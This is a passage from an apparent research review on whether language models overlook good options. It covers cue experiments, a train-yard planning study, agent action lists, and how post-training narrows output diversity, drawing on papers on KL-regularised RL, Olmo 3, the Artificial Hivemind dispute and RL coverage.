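The cue might work only as a hint. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing anything about those Games. The test for this paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as two places, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. It used only pairs for which the model had rated the two tokens about equally likely, and only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely ones.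 If the cue were just a hint, the model should be equally confident when it continues "P" to Paris and "L" to London on the 1900 question.

Four models were more confident in their continuations after the right start than after the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between the two starts by confidence raised the share of exactly correct answers from 15.3% to 25.3%, while always giving the right start raised it to 30.1%. The models therefore have some ability to recognise answers they were unlikely to begin.

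That ability falls short of what premise 1 requires, because this test compares the right start with a wrong one chosen by the researchers rather than by the model. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for two-thirds of the questions. The model continued the right start more confidently than most of the alternatives, but usually less confidently than the start it would have chosen itself. Judged by confidence, it mostly preferred its own wrong answer. It might choose differently if it could compare two finished answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

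Whether a model produces a right answer also depends on how many samples it is given. When Llama 3.1 8B could reason before answering, 16 samples were enough to produce a right answer for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected. For the 70B version, the figure was 62%.

### A good move that people and a planner overlook

A model could be poor at recalling facts, such as which companies make buses, and good at thinking of things to do, or the other way round. A trivia question specifies the kind of answer to look for, and the answer doesn't depend on the asker's circumstances. Someone with a broken oven has to think of borrowing a kitchen without being told to look for one, and how useful a school's kitchen would be depends on the size of its oven and whether anyone is there to open the door.

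The clearest experiments on overlooked actions tested people and a planning program rather than a language model. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) used a game set in a train yard. The player has five moves to push cargo onto targets while a train crosses the grid. Each piece of cargo is worth one or two points. If the train hits a piece, the train stops and the player loses the points that piece is worth. Flipping a switch makes the train turn.

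During 60 practice rounds, switching the train away from cargo often saved points, but pushing cargo in front of it only lost them. The test then added two new situations in which the best move gives up one point to save two. In a "switch sacrifice", that move diverts the train away from valuable cargo and into less valuable cargo. In a "push sacrifice", it pushes less valuable cargo in front of the train, so that the train stops before it reaches the valuable cargo.

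| Condition | Push sacrifice solved | Switch sacrifice solved |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: seven-second wait before moving | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| Experiment 2: seven-second wait before moving | 59.7% | 96.3% |
| Experiment 2: seven-second limit | 36.9% | 84.3% |
| Experiment 3: seven-second limit, after practice | 17.4% | 66.0% |
| Experiment 3: seven-second limit, no practice | 15.6% | 53.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the push never occurs to many people because it hasn't been useful before, which fits the two-stage account of Morris and colleagues. Time pressure hurt performance most on the push sacrifices, as expected if people needed the time to think of more moves. Practice helped with the switch but made little difference to the push. But once people had solved their first push sacrifice, their success rate on later ones rose by about 13 percentage points, with no similar rise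 for the switch.

People may have thought of the push and decided against it. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the game is so simple that anyone who thought of the push would see that it was best. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it by asking participants to compare the push with their own move, and a time limit leaves people less time both to think of moves and to judge them.

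This doubt does not apply to the planner, which simulates sequences of moves under the exact rules of the game and so gets the true score of any sequence it tries. To choose moves to simulate, it uses a neural network that estimates the value of each move, trained on 200,000 boards of the kinds used in practice. It favours moves the network rates highly and occasionally tries one at random. With few simulations, the planner did much worse on push sacrifices than on anything else, and the difference shrank with more simulations.

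The network had learned to overrate the switch and underrate the push. Overrating a move does little harm because the planner soon simulates it and corrects the estimate, but the planner may never simulate a move that the network underrates. When the researchers removed the network, the planner no longer had special difficulty with push sacrifices. Training had improved the planner on the other three kinds of board but made it worse on push-sacrifice boards.

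A language model's training could steer it away from good options in the same way. The analogy is weaker for recognising good options, because the planner can calculate exactly what a push will achieve, while a language model has to judge whether the school kitchen would work.

### Agents with and without a list of actions

A comparison in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) seems to supply the missing evidence about language models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted household tasks in a text game, such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. One version of the prompt listed every action allowed at that moment, and the other did not.

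| Measure, before any extra training | With list | Without list |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeed | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | 56.20% | 1.09% |
| Steps on which no action was carried out | 63% | 98% |

This result does not by itself show that the model recognises good actions but cannot generate them. The prompt without the list still gave templates for 11 kinds of action, including "heat (object) with (receptacle)", so the model already had the general idea of heating something in an appliance. It did not have the list of exact commands that would work at that moment, such as "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". If it wrote "heat the apple in the microwave", the game would reject the command even though the model had proposed the right option.

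The last row of the table suggests that invalid commands account for much of the difference. The game rejects commands that have the wrong form or are impossible in the current situation, such as taking something from a closed drawer. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found a similar weakness in four models on planning problems, where the most frequent failure was an action that the situation didn't allow.

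Che and colleagues trained the model to predict what the game would show next, but decided each reward by coin flip, regardless of its prediction. Afterwards, without a list, it solved 74% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts. Random rewards cannot teach a model which action is right, so it probably had much of the necessary ability already. The trained model weighed two or more possible actions on 8.3% of the steps that the researchers checked, compared with 1.0% before training. It may have improved partly by considering more options, but it also wrote fewer commands that failed.

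The list reminds the model of possible actions, but it also gives their correct wording and shows which ones are possible now. For example, "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" appears only if the apple can be heated at that point. The model might choose that command because of this extra information, even if it could not have judged the idea on its own.

How a tester asks about an option also affects whether the model seems to recognise it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested 90 combinations of model and prompt and found that yes-or-no verdicts shifted with a general bias towards one reply, while the ranking of the answers barely changed. Asking the model to choose between the school kitchen and its own plan would avoid that problem.

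For the household tasks, a more direct test would start with actions that the model never proposes, in any wording, when it isn't given the list. The tester would show the model one of these actions beside its own proposal, both written as valid commands, and ask which it would take. The game can check the result, so the test would also show whether the model was right to switch.

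## Why post-training narrows what a model proposes

Premise 2 is that post-training makes models miss more options. Researchers have blamed this on the tastes of the people who compare replies, the example replies that models imitate, the training objective, and the chat format.

### A taste for familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), named after a prompting method it also introduces, argues that raters bring this taste to their comparisons of model replies. It calls the effect typicality bias, and measures how typical a reply y is by its probability under the base model, p(y). The reward that training extracts from the raters' judgements is then

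r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y)

where r_true(y) is the reply's real merit and α is the strength of the bias.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ p)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / p(y)) over the replies that π produces. It is zero while the trained model still matches the base model and grows as the two drift apart, so β sets the price of leaving the starting model. At the best π, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain, which means that r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y)) has the same value for every reply. Solving for π gives

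π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The bias term in the reward contributes a factor exp(α log p(y) / β), which is p(y) to the power α/β. So

π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. If raters consider all five bakery options equally good, the last factor cancels, and training raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales. With α = 2β, the power is 3.

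| Option | One draw, base | One draw, after | Eight draws, base | Eight draws, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency repair | 40% | 72% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Refund | 25% | 18% | 90% | 79% |
| Subcontracting | 20% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Late delivery | 10% | 1.1% | 57% | 9% |
| School kitchen | 5% | 0.14% | 34% | 1.1% |

A 95% chance of seeing the kitchen at least once used to take 59 draws and now takes more than 2,100.

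The table treats each option as a single text, whereas the formula applies the power to each wording separately. Suppose two options each have a 40% chance, but one is always worded the same way and the other has eight wordings at 5% each. Cubing the probability of each wording makes the first option 64 times as likely as the second. An idea with no stock phrase would therefore lose more probability than the table shows.

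But the bias matters most when options are close in merit. The base model is eight times as likely to propose the repair as the kitchen, so the bias gives the repair a lead of α log 8, or about 2.1α. If raters see that the kitchen is better and reward it by more than this lead, training improves its odds against the repair. The account predicts the loss of a good unusual option only when raters miss its advantage or undervalue it.

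To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a public collection of rated replies. It took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more probable reply got the higher helpfulness rating. It estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. This supports the direction of the effect, although equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and raters may have had good reason to prefer the more predictable one. The size of the effect is less certain because the test used the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole reply. We therefore can't calculate γ by putting 0.57 into the formula.

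### An objective with one peak

Raters' tastes may not even be necessary. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and compare any two replies a and b:

π(a) / π(b) = p(a) / p(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Small differences in reward become huge differences in probability when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. If a scoring model gives the kitchen 0.81 and the repair 0.80, the trained model will almost always propose the kitchen. If the scores were swapped, it would almost always propose the repair, even though a difference this small may be pure noise.

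When two answers earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Such ties are common with checkable rewards, where every answer that passes earns 1. The repair stays eight times as likely as the kitchen however weak the penalty is, so a model that strongly favors one of two passing answers before training still favors it as strongly afterward.

At the exact optimum, checkable rewards would not make a rare correct option rarer. If the refund and the late delivery failed the check and training eliminated them, the kitchen's share would rise from 5% to 7.7%. But training may not reach that optimum. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a model cannot represent the filtered distribution exactly and the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak, training drifts towards models that give nearly the same valid answer every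 time. *SAGE* (2026) adds that training multiplies existing probabilities, so correct solutions that start out very rare remain neglected even when they earn a reward.

Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective causes the narrowing. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" form heavily penalises a model for producing outputs that its target rarely produces, but not for leaving out many that the target does produce. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same diagnosis. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that switching to the "forward" form as a penalty also changes the target, and the new target may be just as narrow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, which the penalty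 only counteracts.

The ratio formula gives the extra reward a good but rare reply needs to become as likely as a good common one. For the kitchen to become as likely as the repair, the bonus is β log 8. To test their diagnosis, GX-Chen and colleagues added such bonuses when training language models and a model that designs molecules. Variety increased and quality did not fall. Since they changed only the rewards, the objective must be at least part of the cause.

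### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the losses stage by stage. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3 with 12 versions made from it:

- The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.
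- The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million direct replies by a wider range of sources, followed by the same two later stages.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Every version generated 16 outputs per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. They used a separate model to turn each output into a vector that represents its meaning. They defined semantic diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors, so outputs with the same meaning score about 0.

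| Change in semantic diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

Post-training reduced the variety of content in the outputs. On story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Across all tasks, a set of 16 outputs went from the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct outputs to about 1.8. The stories also got better according to a judge model, which preferred the finished Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

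Instruct's 38% is a net figure. Its fine-tuning started from a model that Think's fine-tuning had already narrowed, and the broader replies restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Fine-tuning can therefore also widen a model's outputs.

The RL-Zero result is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't narrow models, because most of these models had changed relatively little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50–61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning did sharply reduce diversity on GSM8K, by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

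Writing out the reasoning first might commit a model to one answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the Think models answered at once. They conclude that this restored no diversity. Their tables support that conclusion on 12 of the 15 tasks, where the finished model's diversity score changed by less than 0.06, but not on the three summarisation tasks. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220, not far below the base model's 0.279. However, the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the added variety probably comes from bad summaries. On the other tasks, the narrowness is in the weights and does not depend on the written reasoning.

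### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

A model's outputs become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because wrong answers can differ in many ways. To separate this effect from a loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all outputs and across only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the score over all outputs fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Over correct outputs, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. So about 70% of the lost diversity was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from getting rid of wrong ones. The paper reports these shares by task:

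| Task | Share of the loss that was narrowing among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83% |
| GSM8K, algebra and geometry | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

Single pairs of models can differ from these figures, as the 70% for Think on GSM8K does.

The code results are the least reliable. The vectors come from a model built for ordinary sentences, so they may miss differences between programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead, the diversity score fell from 0.927 in the base model to 0.590 in Think. On HumanEval, the base model solved so few problems that its diversity score for correct programs is based on a small and probably easy part of the test.

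An overall diversity score can also obscure a loss of diversity among correct answers. On HumanEval, one RL-Zero model with longer training on code was slightly more diverse than the base model overall (0.439 against 0.411), but less diverse among correct programs (0.071 against 0.123).

Repeated sampling helps less when a model gives fewer distinct answers. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, though Think, at 93%, also had less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this method lowered accuracy because the models repeatedly gave the same misconception.

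Coverage, the share of problems on which at least one of 16 answers was right, held up much better than diversity. On GSM8K it was 94–97% both before and after post-training. On geometry it rose from 50% in the base model to about 60% in Think and 63% in Instruct. A model can evidently lose most of its variety and still include a right answer as often as before, although coverage on TruthfulQA fell from 28.5% to about 19% in both post-trained models.

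### Separating the causes

Most of the Think line's loss of diversity came before its preference training, so preference data cannot directly explain that part. But the two models that wrote its training examples had already been through post-training, so the examples may have passed on an earlier bias. In the Instruct line, preference training did remove a good deal of diversity. However, some of those preferences were a GPT model's judgements, so this is only indirect evidence about what human raters prefer.

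Other models follow a different pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization reduced it. This makes it unlikely that the same stage is responsible in every model. The result is consistent with the view that most diversity is lost at whichever stage first introduces narrow data.

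The strongest experiments concern the example replies used in fine-tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that models wrote less varied stories the more closely they fitted these examples, and that adding more examples reduced variety further. They also found that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than small ones, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. Closer fitting would explain this pattern, because a bigger model can copy a narrow set of examples more exactly.

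Fine-tuning on varied examples has the opposite effect. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same prompt coincide. In the bakery example, this rate is the sum of the squared probabilities, 27.5% for the base model and 56% after applying the power of 3. Before fine-tuning, the answers of three small assistant models to three opinion surveys typically coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of real respondents, while a fourth model was closer to the human rate. Fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 human answers brought the median for all four models to within 10% of the human rate on every survey.

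The survey prompts listed the possible answers, so the models did not have to generate any. In a second experiment, the same models wrote programs. Two started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level. Imitation thus tends to reproduce the variety of its examples, although very small training sets can distort the result. Training on a few survey answers made the fourth model much narrower before more data corrected it.

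Researchers can sometimes identify the examples responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a story cliché involving a lighthouse and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

The evidence on chat format is harder to interpret. Yun and colleagues (2025) argue that chat templates, the fixed markers placed around each message, reduce diversity by themselves. Testing this would require running the same weights on the same prompts with and without the template. Inserting an empty reasoning block does not test it, because that leaves the rest of the template in place.

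*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts that called for an even spread over several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. The paper attributes this to post-training for instruction following. Decoding settings are not the main cause, since for some prompts the top option's raw score was more than 14 points above the alternative, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1.

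### When the other view becomes hard to recognise

Narrow training may change more than a model's first answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, training separate copies towards each side. Each question described an everyday decision and offered two reasonable actions, one for each side.

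As expected, supervised fine-tuning soon led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions. It also made them worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. Preference training had similar effects. With the number of training steps held fixed, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made the models even worse at following that instruction. This comparison changes the objective but keeps the data the same, so it is further evidence that the objective contributes to the narrowing.

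A model that ignores such an instruction may recognize which answer fits but not give it, or may no longer be able to recognize it. To test which, Dierking and colleagues described one side's principle and asked the models which of the two actions expressed it. The models' ability to match action and principle declined at about the same rate as their ability to follow the instruction, and most failures to follow it occurred on questions where the model also failed at matching. A little extra training on the matching task alone raised both abilities in the Llama models from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. However, some of the recovery may be due to similar wording in the two prompts.

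If post-training can also weaken recognition, showing the model a missing option may not be enough. But the models were tested on matching an action to a stated principle, which is different from judging which of two plans is better. Their training was also deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixture used to train a commercial assistant. The loss appeared more slowly in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the other side's action from a pair could still argue for it in their own words.

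### Repairs during training

The remedies target the suspected causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the objective by dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability. The reward for the kitchen, at 5%, would be multiplied by 20, and the reward for the repair, at 40%, by 2.5. An answer's advantage then shrinks as it becomes more common. *Beyond Mode Collapse* instead trains the model to match a target distribution across a group of sampled answers, and *SAGE* reshapes the starting distribution from which the penalty measures distance.

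In Dierking and colleagues' method, the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from that mix while still raising the reward. In two preliminary trials with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method concentrated answers on the rewarded side of one disagreement while bringing the mix of answers on another closer to its target.

Springer and colleagues address narrow examples by separating what a reply is about from how well it is written. During pretraining, each document comes with a short annotation of its topic and other features, which the model learns to write before the text. During fine-tuning, the model is trained to write good replies to given annotations, but the training signal excludes the annotations, so their variety should survive. When used, the model first samples an annotation, then writes a reply to fit it. On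 story prompts, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. The method has to begin in pretraining, so a developer cannot simply add it to a finished model.

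## When low diversity means a better option is missing

Losing variety harms a decision only if a better option is lost too. Premise 3 is that this happens. Diversity scores can't test this premise because they measure how much options differ from one another, not how good they are.

Suppose two models each give the bakery's owner four suggestions. One proposes repairing the oven, refunding the couple, subcontracting the order and delivering late. The other proposes the school kitchen in four different wordings. The first model gives four options and the second gives only one, but that one is the best plan.

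The same thing can happen with probabilities. One summary of variety is the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely options that would be just as varied. It equals e raised to the power of the Shannon entropy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances in one draw | Repair, refund, subcontracting and late delivery, 25% each | Repair 90%, school kitchen 10% |
| Effective number of options | 4 | 1.4 |
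| Chance that eight draws include the kitchen | 0% | 57% |

Evidence for premise 3 therefore has to include some judgement of the options themselves.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured variety on a large scale but did not study quality. They collected real chatbot requests that have many acceptable answers and had 25 models each answer 100 of them 50 times. Like Karouzos and colleagues, they measured how alike replies were by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

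The main example was a request for a metaphor about time. In the original version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that the 1,250 replies formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 models and had a language model label what each of the 750 replies compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors. Rarer comparisons included a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. In 2,150 replies that the original researchers shared, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. Both sets of replies have one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, instead of two clusters.

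This matters for option generation because a metaphor that turns up occasionally will turn up again given enough samples. However, much of the tail comes from five of the 15 models, which often answered with a list. Of the 37 comparisons in the replies, 26 appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and the effective number of comparisons fell from 6.2 to 1.9. Eight of these replies picked at random would include something other than a river about 72% of the time, but that figure pools all 15 models, and one of them might write about rivers every time.

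Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the similarity scores. The original baseline was pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Almost any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic. A more demanding comparison uses replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how the researchers grouped replies by idea, 20–32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, so two replies can score above 0.8 and still contain different options.

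Much of the original finding holds. In the original data, 61% of pairs of replies to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with min-p sampling, a decoding rule meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Repetition also persists in the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, most of them newer, which had an average similarity of about 0.8 between their own replies.

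Nobody has measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. The comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, and people might favour it as heavily as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

The two groups also disagreed about remedies. Because min-p left most of the repetition in place, the original paper called for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampling rule's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially as the data from min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity. They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The pooled replies became almost three times as varied by effective rank, a measure of how many directions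 the vectors spread in. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the number of replies that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Among the replies it could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious. Jiang and colleagues now describe the two clusters as "visually prominent regions" of a plot and treat inference-time changes as part of the solution alongside training.

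Neither side tested whether the missing metaphors were better. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare pairs of replies to open-ended requests, the judges often disagreed about which was better. If many metaphors are about equally good, someone who needs one loses little by getting the river metaphor. Readers who see the same metaphor everywhere may lose more, but that is a separate problem from one person making a bad decision.

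### Advice from a crowd and from a model

Practical decisions are a better test, since some options work out better than others. *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making* (Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed, 2025) used 106 posts from r/Advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers what to do. Annotators listed every distinct action proposed in the comments, about 14 per post on average. For 75 posts, they could also tell which actions the poster had taken or promised to take. Three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then listed as many relevant actions as they could for each post.

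The models' lists contained only 1.6–4.3% of the actions on the crowd's lists and 2.1–6.5% of the actions that the people asking had adopted. Showing the models examples of complete lists helped only slightly. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the models missed nearly everything people in the situation found worth doing.

However, the matching rules were very strict. In the paper's example, an office worker has eaten a cookie belonging to a colleague, B. "Tell B that you took the cookie" counts as a different action from telling both B and the human resources department. Adding the condition that the worker values B's friendship also makes it a different action. Even the two annotators, working from the same comments, produced lists in which 36% of the actions had no match in the other's list. Looser rules would raise the models' scores, though it's hard to say by how much.

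The comparison is also between one model and dozens of people. The average post had about 36 comments in the dataset, and roughly half of those contained no proposal, so a typical commenter must have missed most of the list too.

For every action on the crowd's list, the models proposed between 1.1 and 1.6 that no commenter had mentioned. Annotators rated most of a sample of the models' suggestions as useful. A person who consulted both the forum and a model would therefore have had far more options than with either alone. But Kostiuk and colleagues did not ask the models to compare the actions they had missed with the ones they had proposed. The crowd's ideas may not have been among the options the models considered, or the models may have ranked them below their own.

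### Adding alternatives to a two-way choice

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people prefer options that a short list leaves out. They assembled 307 moral dilemmas with two options each, about half from film plots and the rest about situations that AI agents might face. Human writers or GPT-5 then added a compromise and a reframed alternative to each dilemma. A compromise keeps something important from both original options. A reframed alternative changes the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. If the bakery's owner thought she had to choose between a refund and a late cake, a late cake at half price would be a compromise, and borrowing the school's kitchen would be a reframing.

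When people could choose among all four options, they picked one of the added alternatives about 60% of the time, so they usually judged that the original pair lacked the best option. Film dilemmas about safety were an exception, as people rarely chose either alternative. This is good evidence that better options often lie outside a narrow set. It isn't evidence that a model would have missed them, because the researchers made the original sets narrow on purpose.

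Models were good at writing such alternatives. The researchers had alternatives by graduate students and graduate degree holders for 164 of the dilemmas, and asked models to write their own. Evaluators then compared the alternatives in pairs for a sample of 100 cases. The table gives the share of comparisons each source won.

| Source | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
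|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

All three models beat the human writers overall, but not always on feasibility. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won most often overall but were only about as feasible as the human ones, and Qwen's were less feasible. Experts who scored the alternatives against checklists found a similar trade-off. GPT-5 scored highest for reframing the conflict, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for proposals that fitted the facts of the scenario. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the scores don't show whether they would have worked, for example whether the school would have unlocked its kitchen.

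The models also received instructions to write a compromise or a reframing, with an explanation of what that meant, which an ordinary user might not provide. The results show that models can write a good third option when asked for one. Someone who only described the same dilemma and asked what to do might get one of the two original options back.

On average, 15 models picked an added alternative 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written it, but only 41% of the time when a person had. People's choices hardly depended on the author. The two groups of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap, and Choi and colleagues don't treat the difference as proof of bias. But if models do favour text in a model's style, a model being tested for practical unawareness might reject a good option because a person had worded it, or accept a poor one because another model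 had. Rewriting both options in the same style before the comparison would reduce this risk.

### The order in which options come up

People seem to think of their better options early. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* reports three experiments on everyday decisions in which people's first options tended to be similar to one another and of high value, while later options were more varied and worse. The researchers measured value with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive a text sounds, so the measure may be rough. Still, the pattern suggests that average quality usually falls as variety increases, as it did for the students in Del Missier and colleagues' study.

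Dracheva and Phillips, in *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space* (2025), gave 134 people three minutes to list options for predicaments such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport. People typically listed seven to ten. They mostly moved between similar ideas and occasionally jumped to a very different one, pausing slightly longer before larger jumps. They also slowed down the longer they stayed with one kind of idea, perhaps because few of that kind were left.

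Models differ in the order in which they generate options. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024) found that GPT-3 kept returning to kinds of option it had already covered, whereas people tended to move on. GPT-4 returned less often than people did and spent less time on each kind. Both models are now old, and the study compared the order of the options, not their quality.

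*Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) studied how people and models come up with unusual uses for objects. Some people explored a few kinds of use in depth while others ranged widely, and the two approaches led to similar creativity scores. Individual models leaned towards one approach or the other, and those that ranged more widely scored higher.

A model that changes direction after one or two suggestions might suggest the school kitchen sooner than a person who begins by listing every repair service in town. But it might also move on from "find another oven" after suggesting a rival bakery, and miss the school kitchen. Measures of how far apart successive options are can't distinguish these cases.

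### Correct solutions that training makes rarer

In mathematics and programming, answers can be checked, so it is possible to establish that a model has lost a correct option and now produces only wrong ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such losses by drawing large numbers of samples from models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem.

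An invented example illustrates how the lead can change hands. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and a harder one on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average coverage of the two problems is then:

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

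Real results fit this pattern. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school contest, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one sample, while coverage with 256 samples steadily fell. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap. When they added a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, which might be expected to protect coverage, coverage with 128 samples dropped sharply and accuracy with one sample stayed about the same.
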